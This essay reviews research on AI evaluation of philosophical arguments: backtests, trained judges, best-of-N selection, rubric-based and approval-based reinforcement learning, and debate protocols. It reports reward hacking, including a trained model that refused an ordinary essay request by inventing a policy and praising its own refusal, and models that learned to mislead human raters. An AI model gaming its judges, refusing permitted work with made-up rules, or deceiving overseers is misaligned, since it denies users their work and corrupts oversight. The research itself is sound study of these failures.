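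So far, nobody appears to have used such a model to judge philosophical arguments. Yakura and colleagues used talkie to study living people, and found that talking to it made them less inclined to think people in the past were more moral. The nearest thing to a philosophical backtest is in physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained on text from before 1900, then trained to explain why its physics can't account for results such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on its maker's test, but people picked out the contradictions it practised on, so the score doesn't show that it can recognise a good objection unprompted.

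Existing models are also too weak for a Gettier backtest to mean much. Levine and colleagues report that, given examples of computer programs, their models could write only one-line programs or slightly modify the examples. They estimate that they can collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4o, a later and more capable model, did little better than guessing on LMCA's pairs of critiques. If a weaker model with a 1930 cutoff misjudged Gettier's argument, it would probably be because it misjudges most arguments. *GPT-1964* has the cutoff closest to Gettier's paper, though it is slightly too late. Its maker also warns that it is "mostly useless" because training on so many newspapers made it write like a newspaper.

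Later knowledge can also enter a model despite a cutoff. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War because the filters missed some newer text. Levine and colleagues also trained it to follow instructions by having a modern Claude model grade its answers. If they had trained it to evaluate arguments that way, it could have learned standards that Gettier helped to shape.

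Gettier's paper wouldn't be a clean test even if the cutoff were perfectly enforced. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who correctly believes that the late prime minister's name began with B. The man is thinking of Balfour, but the late prime minister was Campbell-Bannerman. Russell says that this true belief isn't knowledge, because it rests on a false one. A model trained only on text up to 1930 might rate Gettier's paper highly because its training data included Russell's example, or poorly because, on Verhaegh's account, the search for necessary and sufficient conditions hadn't started yet.

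Researchers in other fields also have trouble telling prediction from memory. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tests whether a system given only astronomy papers up to 2020 can propose questions that later research answered. It compares a modern language model with a simple program that finds pairs of papers making opposing claims about the same object. The program has no language model, so it can't have memorized later papers, yet it still finds some signal. A philosophical backtest could include a similar comparison, though a simple program would struggle to find good objections.

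The bigger limitation is that a backtest would still depend on expert opinion to decide which arguments count as settled. No observation or proof showed that Gettier was right, but philosophers came to accept his verdict. Using opinions other than the ones the model learned from would still be a real improvement, because the test would penalise an evaluator that had merely absorbed the prejudices of its time. But few arguments have clearly changed in standing and then kept their new standing. With ten of them, an evaluator that guessed at random whether each would hold up would get at least eight right about one time in eighteen.

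### Choosing a method by its record

Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI, for using checkable questions to choose which AI system to consult on uncheckable ones. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. They would all answer verifiable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and people would then ask the most accurate system about philosophy. In a variant, people would combine the philosophical answers of several of the most accurate systems.

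Using these tests to judge philosophical ability assumes that success on verifiable questions carries over to philosophy. Current models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. When Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, the median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, slightly below the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind.

Suppose developers test ten methods on verifiable questions, and the scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the best method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If philosophical ability correlates with those scores at 0.68, that method's expected advantage in philosophy is about one standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.2, it is only about 0.3. Both figures are relative to the average method, so the winner may still be bad at philosophy.

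The correlation among Shulman's systems could well be much lower than 0.68. Some of the models in Epoch AI's comparison are more capable than others, which makes them better at almost everything. Shulman's systems would all be superintelligent and would differ mainly in how they reason, so that source of correlation would be much weaker. Tasks that can be scored automatically also can't show how well any ability carries over to questions nobody can check.

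Results from the Conceptual Reasoning Index give another reason for caution. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their own company's models on many outside benchmarks, but none of them led on the index. Refusals don't explain Fable 5's result, because Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers where it refused. Because there are only three cases and leading models often score close together, these results show only that the best model on checkable tasks isn't always the best at conceptual reasoning.

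Bentham's Bulldog raises the deeper difficulty that getting some philosophical questions right may require the right starting intuitions. The experience machine is an example. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, is a very simple theory, and the main evidence against it here is the intuition that refusing the machine is reasonable. A system that strongly favors simple theories may keep hedonism and reject the intuition, while one that gives more weight to intuitions about cases will probably do the reverse. The first system might win every forecasting contest because simple theories predict well, but nobody has checked whether simplicity is also a good guide to what is valuable.

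Bentham's Bulldog answers that if systems with excellent records elsewhere can't do philosophy, it is hard to see how people could be confident that any system had the right answers. That may be true, but it shows only that the proposal is the best available option, not that the winner is trustworthy.

Researchers could test part of the assumption now. They could give copies of one model different instructions about how to reason, rank the copies on forecasts and proofs, and see whether the ranking also holds when the copies evaluate altered philosophical arguments like the one about Smith's hunch. Using one model would keep general ability roughly constant. If the rankings were unrelated, that would count strongly against Shulman's proposal. If they matched, success on forecasts and proofs would carry over at least to finding philosophical mistakes that people can recognise, but the experiment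 would not test the choice between simplicity and intuition.

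## Training evaluators on expert ratings and optimizing against them

Researchers can use ratings like LMCA's to train evaluators as well as test them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an August 2026 experiment that fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, on part of the LMCA dataset. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, in this case critiques paired with an expert's rating.

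### A rating from one digit

Language models usually reason in writing before they rate an LMCA critique. The reasoning varies between attempts, so researchers average the ratings from several attempts, which takes a lot of compute. Written reasoning also complicates training. The simplest way to teach a model to reason toward the right rating is to show it examples of good reasoning, but LMCA's raters left mostly scores and few comments.

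The researchers therefore asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could read off the probabilities of the ten digits, rescale them to add up to 1, and use them to compute a weighted average, which is the same every time for a given critique. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, its rating is 7.1 out of 9, or 0.79.

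Skipping the reasoning made Qwen only slightly less accurate. In a small test before training, its weighted pairwise ranking error was 0.108 with the single digit and 0.100 with reasoning. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, whose error was 0.065 with the single digit and 0.050 with reasoning, although the researchers had to approximate its digit probabilities by averaging eight quick ratings. Skipping the reasoning may therefore reduce accuracy more as models get better at reasoning about philosophy.

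One way to train the model would be to push its average towards the expert's rating, but a model can match that rating on average while predicting something very different. Suppose the expert gave a critique 0.5, which is 4.5 on the digit scale. A model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 9 also averages 4.5, so its answer would count as perfect in training, even though it predicts that the critique is either worthless or flawless.

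The researchers instead set a target probability for each digit, using a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating. If m is that rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target for digit d is

q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − m)² / 2σ²)

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy, −Σ q(d) log p(d), where p(d) is the model's own probability for the digit. With m = 4.5 and σ = 1, the target puts about 70 percent on 4 and 5 and another 26 percent on 3 and 6. A model that put all its probability on 0 and 9 would have an enormous loss. The curve also suits noisy ratings, because an expert who gave 0.5 might have given 0.6 on another day, so a model that outputs 0.6 should incur very little loss.

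### How much the training helped

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on each training set for three passes through the data. All five copies ranked held-out critiques better than the original model did. They closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8, which reasoned at length, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The training sets overlap, so the five tests are not independent, but a lucky split is unlikely to explain the improvement.

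Three epochs were too few. On one of the five divisions, the ranking error was 0.1106 before training and 0.0758 after three epochs. The researchers then trained another copy for twelve epochs, setting aside a quarter of the training positions to monitor progress, and the error fell to 0.0532. By then the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly. It also did better on new examples, although such a close fit is often a sign that a model has memorized its training examples and will do worse on new ones. The result comes from a single division, so the exact figure could easily change with another.

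The longer-trained model learned from only 262 critiques. At the pace of LMCA's raters, one person could rate that many in 22 to 66 hours. Qwen could probably already tell many good critiques from bad ones, and the training got it to use that ability when asked for a rating, since 262 scores seem too few to teach a model to judge philosophy. This fits Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition, and suggests that untrained models' scores on LMCA understate what they can do.

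Some of the improvement may also come from learning Emery Cooper's personal standards, since almost all the critiques have a rating from her.

### What the training changed

Most of the improvement was in rating weak critiques. On one test set, the expert scored 100 critiques at 0.1 or below. The table shows how the original Qwen rated them and how often the trained model still rated them very highly.

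| Author of the weak critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model: rated 0.9 or above | Trained model: rated 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because a bell-curve target pulls extreme ratings inwards. There is no digit above 9 to balance the ones below it, so with a curve two digits wide, a model that matched its target exactly would rate even a flawless critique only 0.86. The drop in ranking error is better evidence, since lowering every rating by the same amount would not change their order.

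The researchers suggest that the original model took fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality, which could explain why it overrated language models' critiques more often than people's. But it also gave worthless critiques written by people an average score of 0.62, so its poor judgment mostly wasn't specific to machine-written prose. Some of the difference may also arise because the team chose some of LMCA's machine-written critiques for having fooled earlier AI evaluators.

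The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to see whether it had merely learned to mark down a certain style. It still outperformed the original model, and both models gave the critiques almost the same ratings as before the rewording. So the trained model hadn't just memorized phrases that go with low scores.

Mandarin translations change the wording far more. After three epochs, the trained model did worse than the original model on the translations in two of the five divisions. Longer training seems to fix this, at least in the division where the researchers tried it. In that division, the error on translations fell from 0.098 before training to 0.084 after three epochs and 0.055 after twelve, nearly as low as in English.

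An evaluator could still pass both tests by relying on cues that rewording and translation don't change, such as a critique's length, how many objections it raises, or whether it makes a generic complaint that would apply to almost any position. For example, "nobody is ever fully justified" is generic in any language. An evaluator could learn to score it low for that reason, rather than because it attacks a claim that isn't part of the definition of knowledge. The evaluator would then also give a low score to a generic complaint that was right. Pairs of critiques that differ only in whether the objection works would reveal whether an evaluator relies on such cues.

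### Picking the best of many

The experiment tested the judge on critiques that were not written to score well with it. The researchers describe optimizing models against such judges as the natural next step. The simplest way to do this is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Wei Dai worries about an extreme version of this procedure, a search for the highest-scoring arguments.

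Suppose a model writes critiques, of which 10 percent are good, with a true quality of 0.9, and the rest are weak, with a true quality of 0.1. The evaluator scores every good critique correctly. It also scores the weak ones correctly, except that one critique in 500 is a weak one with some feature that earns it a perfect 1. On randomly chosen critiques, this evaluator's scores correlate with true quality at 0.99, which is well above LMCA's ceiling of 0.85. This is what happens as it picks from more critiques:

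| Critiques to pick from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner | Chance that the winner is an overrated weak critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 2% |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 86% |

Choosing the critique the evaluator scores highest helps a lot at first, because good critiques are rare and the evaluator identifies them. Beyond a few dozen candidates, adding more makes the chosen critique worse. With 1,000 candidates, it is hardly better than one chosen at random, even though the evaluator scores it higher than those chosen from smaller pools.

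Not every evaluator fails this way. If true quality and the evaluator's errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are unrelated to quality, picking from more candidates always helps on average. With a correlation of 0.8, the best-scoring of 100 critiques will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in score and about 2 in true quality. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.8 can therefore be safer to optimize against than one with 0.99, because safety depends on how the highest scores arise, and we can tell very little about that from a correlation.

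*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Even when scores follow bell curves, selection can lead to reward hacking if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough. The paper also derives a warning sign that uses only the evaluator's scores and doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. That would be very useful in philosophy, but the method assumes that correct and incorrect answers form two separate groups of scores, and the quality of critiques varies more gradually.

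Experiments with learned evaluators have found the same rise and fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality sometimes rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, and sometimes fell from the start. The problem was worse when the evaluator was trained on noisy ratings or less data. LMCA's ratings are noisy, and the judge is trained on only a few hundred of them, so it is probably easy to exploit.

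Using several evaluators helps when they make different mistakes. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Five copies of Qwen trained on overlapping sets of Cooper's ratings would presumably make many of the same mistakes.

### Training a model against an AI judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each request, a judge scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

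Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how well judges withstand optimization against them on general requests, such as those for essays and advice. They treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores. These judges rated responses from 0 to 9, and during training the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as in the Qwen experiment. They then trained other models to score highly with the small judges and checked the results with the large one. The table shows each judge's agreement with the large model, with 100 being perfect.

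| Judge used for training | Agreement with the large model | How the large model scored the resulting answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Higher at first, then much lower |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Higher at first, then much lower |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons before scoring | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, also trained to copy the large model's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
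| 8 billion parameters, also trained to copy the large model's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

The judge that agreed most with the standard on a fixed test was among those that failed, while one with much lower agreement passed, so agreement didn't predict whether a judge would fail in training. This is direct evidence that an evaluator can match expert ratings and still be unsafe to optimize against. The fine-tuned Qwen judge gives its rating without reasoning, and judges of that kind failed every time. Using a larger judge delayed the failure but didn't prevent it.

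The very high scores in the last two rows are also a bad sign. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the models trained this way and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, saying a policy forbade it to write essays. It then added a line announcing the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned this exact request. They repeatedly rewrote the large model's instructions to warn it about the trick, but it still gave the answers high scores.

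The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5. So confirming a result with a second, stronger AI judge may not be enough. This trick is less dangerous than it sounds, because a person would have spotted it immediately. But philosophical critiques could contain subtler versions, such as a sentence that restates the position in a weaker form and then refutes the weaker version.

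### Which biases a model discovers

Ordinary AI judges have many biases at once, so it's hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding known biases. They added 0.5 to an AI judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The feature was certain favored words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout. They then trained a small model on the total and tracked the original score separately.

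The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight experiments. When the requests tested how well it followed instructions, it started exploiting the favored words around step 116 of training, the layout around step 301 and self-praise around step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to early training, when successful answers contained the favored words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones, so rewarding success also made the words more common. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so rewarding success discouraged it.

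The damage could be large. Before training on health questions, the model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

If this pattern holds in philosophy, models will first exploit features that good critiques tend to have. Philosophers often draw distinctions and invent counterexamples, so training against an evaluator that slightly overrates these would soon produce critiques full of pointless distinctions and counterexamples that don't work. In the other two experiments, the model never learned to exploit the blessings when following instructions or the layout when answering health questions, probably because it rarely produced either by chance. The judge still had these faults, and the model might have learned to exploit them in a longer training run.

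### Written criteria

Developers often try to make a judge harder to fool by giving it a list of criteria instead of asking for an overall impression. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach with questions about medicine and science. One AI judge decided during training which criteria an answer met, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions. At each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected.

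With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a much better judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims an answer only hinted at, or accepted statements that were merely on roughly the right topic.

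A philosophical evaluator could easily make these mistakes. For example, the critique about full justification needs the premise that people plainly do know things, but never states it. A judge that fills in missing claims would grade the critique as if it had. Training against such a judge would reward critiques that hint at good objections without making them.

A better judge doesn't help when the criteria leave something out. After a model was trained with the stronger judge in medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78 percent when it didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate and much more long-winded. About 90 percent of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for containing something, and only about 9 percent concerned errors or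 things to avoid.

LMCA's rubric is better in this respect because it scores correctness and dead weight separately, as well as giving an overall rating. But it was designed to help people rate critiques, and nobody knows which faults it would miss in critiques from a model trained to score well on it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

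### Training on people's approval

People can be fooled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval on questions about long stories and on programming problems, using automatic stand-ins for human raters. People then judged the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

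The finding became a standard example of how training on approval can go wrong, but it now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred words. For about 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the model being trained couldn't have known the answer. The automatic rater didn't see the story at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

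Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three experiments and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, with no sign of reward hacking. They didn't repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people. The missing text may not fully explain the earlier reward hacking, because when they cut the stories short again with the newer model, it learned very little but still didn't hack the reward.

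The flawed version of the experiment may be more relevant to philosophy. When the rater could see the story, giving the right answer was a good way to earn a high score. An evaluator of philosophical critiques can read the whole position, so it can check whether a critique attacks a claim the position makes. But it can't look up whether Smith knows who will get the job. When a critique depends on a question like that, a model in training may score higher by sounding right than by being right.

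## Debate between AI systems before a judge

In debate, a second model is rewarded for showing where the first one is wrong, which should make it harder to win approval just by sounding right. Supporters hope debate will let people trust judgments they couldn't check on their own, which is the strongest of the three claims about AI evaluators.

### How a debate goes

Two AI models take turns making statements until a weaker judge picks a winner. Because one model's gain is the other's loss, training teaches each to find mistakes in what the other says.

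In the recursive form of the game, the judge never has to assess a whole argument. Suppose the question is whether the critique "nobody is ever fully justified" refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Alice says it does, and she has to break her case into smaller claims:

1. Nobody is ever fully justified in believing anything.
2. The definition requires full justification.
3. So the definition implies that nobody knows anything.
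4. People do know things.

Bob picks the claim he thinks is false, here the second, and Alice has to defend it. If a claim is still too big to check, she breaks it up again, but this one is small enough already. Without needing a view on scepticism, the judge compares the claim with the definition, which mentions justification but not full justification, and Bob wins.

Honest play should win. If Alice's conclusion is false and follows from her smaller claims, at least one of those claims is false. The same holds for the parts of that claim, and so on down to something the judge can check, so Bob can win by challenging a false claim at each level. If the conclusion is true, Alice can stick to true claims, and every challenge fails. This assumes that Bob can find the false claim at each level and that the judge gets the last one right.

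### What the 2018 result proves

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a formal version of this idea. The number of steps their judge can take grows only as some fixed power of the question's length. If the judge reads a single written argument, it can decide the questions in a class called NP, roughly those where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, such as a filled-in sudoku. A debate between perfect players lets the same judge decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. Mathematicians believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

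A board game shows why debate is more powerful than a written proof. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, 20 by each player, with 30 legal moves at every turn, and the question is whether White can force a win. A written proof would have to answer every move Black might make, which means covering more than 10²⁹ lines of play. In a debate, Alice plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge reads only their 40 moves. If both play perfectly, White wins the game exactly when White can force a win.

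The theorem requires debaters with unlimited computing power who always play their best move, a judge who makes no mistakes about the final position, and a game that ends after a limited number of rounds. Philosophy has no rules that guarantee an ending and a clear winner, as the rules of a board game do.

Under a standard conjecture, each extra round of debate lets the judge decide harder questions. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* uses this idea to measure a problem's difficulty by the number of rounds needed to solve it, either in practice or with infinite computing power. To Dai, philosophy looks like an endless debate.

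The definition of knowledge illustrates his point. Alice defends justified true belief, and Bob answers with Smith's coins. Alice adds the condition that the belief must not rest on a false step. Bob then describes Henry, who drives through a district full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes it is one. Henry's belief doesn't rest on a false step, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. Alice looks like the winner if the debate stops after her repair, but Bob does if it continues for one more round. Perfect players would foresee all this only if the debate has a last round at which the judge's verdict is reliably right.

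### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which can let a false argument win. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob has good general evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but neither he nor Alice can tell which step is false. He has to challenge one, so he picks at random. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the judge finds nothing wrong with the step he picked, and Alice wins.

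The original rules let dishonest debaters win with long arguments. Changing them so that Bob can win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere" doesn't help, because he could say the same about a 1,000-step argument with no mistakes, and the judge couldn't tell it from a flawed one. Honest debaters could then never use long arguments.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and a known example from mathematics shows that such arguments exist. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits all the smaller numbers into ranges and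 says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but not which, so he guesses. She splits the range he chose, and he guesses again. For a number with 600 digits, his chance of reaching a factor is practically zero.

The paradox of the heap is a similar case. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so after 9,999 removals a single grain is a heap. Everyone rejects the conclusion, but philosophers still don't agree on which step fails. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp boundary and that people can't know where it is. If he is right, exactly one step is false and no debater could ever identify it. A judge can reject this conclusion on sight, but debate is meant for cases where the judge has no independent way to assess the conclusion, and in those cases obfuscated arguments are dangerous.

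Obfuscated arguments have also appeared in practice, without anyone planning them, in 2020 experiments by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite these experiments and conclude that debates may naturally drift towards such arguments in some settings.

An earlier remedy, from 2024, dropped recursion and required a debater to write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. An efficient honest debater can then always win, but much of the advantage is lost. In the board game, Alice would again have to write out all the lines of play.

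### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the recursion and changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice earns a reward when she can show that one of his probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. The game goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
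2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the whole claim. Alice's bet pays according to how far that differs from what Bob said before, and she loses the same amount if she bet in the wrong direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for it.
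6. At the bottom, a human judgment settles the last bet.

For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9. Alice bets that this is too high and splits the claim into two parts that must both be true for the claim to hold. If Bob gives each part 0.6 and treats them as independent, the whole claim gets only 0.36, and Alice wins 0.54 times the stakes of that round. If he gives each part 0.95, the whole gets about 0.90, which matches his original answer, so she gains nothing. But if Alice knows that one part is false, she can bet in the next round that 0.95 is too high for that part, and win. Bob therefore does best by being consistent and admitting what he doesn't know.

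Bob can defeat the argument with one false step among 1,000 without finding that step. He can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a probability of 0.999, but the whole argument has a probability of zero. Alice can pick a step and bet that 0.999 is too low, but on average she gains nothing, because she wins 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case.

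Now suppose Alice is honest, all 1,000 steps are true, and Bob says the same thing as before. She can make the same bet and win 0.001 every time. Honesty therefore scores higher than dishonesty, but only by a thousandth of the stakes, and training could easily miss such a small difference.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring the argument to be stable. Let ε be the highest probability that any one part of the argument is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are distributed,

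P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

In the 1,000-step argument, an error probability of 0.001 for each step is enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000. The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim about what most studies of a drug show. Suppose 60 of 90 studies found that the drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong, so each one needs an error probability of at least 1/4, and ρ is 4.

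The same calculation is easy for small philosophical arguments. If an argument has five premises and needs them all, ρ is 5. If it offers five objections to a theory and any one of them would be enough, ρ is 1, because the conclusion holds unless all five fail. Gettier's argument needs his two assumptions and the verdict about at least one of his stories, so its ρ is 3. The protocol therefore suits short arguments, or cases that rest on several separate considerations, much better than long chains of deduction.

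It also matters how many levels of splitting the debate needs. If there are d levels, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim receives on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Any other prover, facing a good estimator, receives on average at most

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. With ρ at 3 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/729. For the comparison to mean anything, η has to be smaller than that. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which multiplies it by more than 500,000. It also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bounds in proofs of this kind are often pessimistic, so a trained estimator might need far less. But if every step has to hold, ρ equals q, and by this bound it would be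 cheaper to read the whole argument.

The protocol errs on the side of rejection. An honest estimator can stop a dishonest prover from winning even when the argument is unstable, but good arguments that exist only in an unstable form also lose. This is a drawback for evaluating philosophy, because a sound but unstable argument would get the same low score as a fraudulent one.

Two further assumptions are hard to meet in philosophy: that the prover has the right answer to every subclaim that could come up, and that the two debaters are about equally capable. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the new protocol, says that if one debater is a stronger model than the other, we should expect it to find arguments the other can't defend against. He suggests using the same model for both roles.

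Three of the authors found and corrected a mistake in an earlier version of the theorem, which defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Debate theorists can thus still find errors in one another's proofs, but readers have fewer ways to discover that a philosophical argument is faulty.

### Experiments with known answers

Most experiments on debate have used questions with an answer key, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the judge was right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate multiple-choice questions about short stories in front of judges who couldn't read the stories. The judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*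 (2024), Khan and colleagues ran similar debates between language models. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, up from 60 percent without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76 percent, up from 48.

Those judges lacked information that the debaters had, and the debaters could quote the story. In philosophical evaluation, the judge can usually read the whole position and the whole critique. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked access to a text, but results were mixed when the judge could already see everything. These results suggest that debate should help most in judging whether a critique attacks something the position says, especially when the position is long, because a debater can quote the relevant sentence.

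All these studies used models that are now outdated, and they may also have been too small to show the main weakness of debate. Irving thinks the experiments since Barnes's have been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more experiments with human participants and datasets built to provoke the problem. Debate could therefore work well on short stories and still fail on arguments of 1,000 steps.

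Human judges also have biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that biases can lead people who check AI outputs into systematic errors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to judge evidence less strictly when it supports what one already believes. A convinced utilitarian judging a debate might accept a weak reply from the utilitarian debater but demand much more from the other side, and could do the same in a second round. Researchers could measure this bias in philosophy by giving the same debate to judges who accept the conclusion and judges who reject it.

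A direct test of whether debate improves philosophical evaluation wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could have a weak model rate critiques with and without a debate, then check whether the debate moves its ratings closer to those of experts. They could make the same comparison without expert ratings by using arguments with a planted flaw, such as Gettier's story rewritten so that Smith's evidence is only a hunch. Experts can already judge such critiques and arguments by reading them, so neither test would show whether debate helps with questions that experts can't judge on their own, which is its ultimate purpose.

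### Winning and being right

Debate can work only if being right makes it easier to win. In a simple model with invented numbers, an honest debater has odds of 2.7 to 1, or about a 73 percent chance, of beating an equally skilled dishonest one. If the dishonest debater's freedom to invent things multiplies its odds by 4.5, the honest debater wins only 38 percent of the time, and training on the judge's verdicts will favor dishonesty. The honest debater's chance depends only on the size of one advantage relative to the other, so it stays the same if both debaters become more persuasive by the same amount.

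When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive debaters, without using the answer key, human judges became better at identifying the right answer. This is encouraging, but the debaters could support true answers with quotations from the story they were debating, an advantage that true answers may not have in philosophy.

Competitive debating is a better guide to what happens when there is no such text to quote. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters. For each debate, five people who didn't know the debaters' identities picked a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2 percent of the time, which would be 256 of the 500 ratings, and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score.

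The model generally scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most qualities of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Yet it didn't win clearly more than half the time, which suggests that style didn't count for much.

A more worrying result for debate as a method is that the raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that side was the model or a person. The study measured who won and how opinions moved, but not which side was right. The opinion shift may also have come first, with raters naming as the winner whichever side had changed their minds. Still, someone who judges many debates could end up with different views because of which side argued better.

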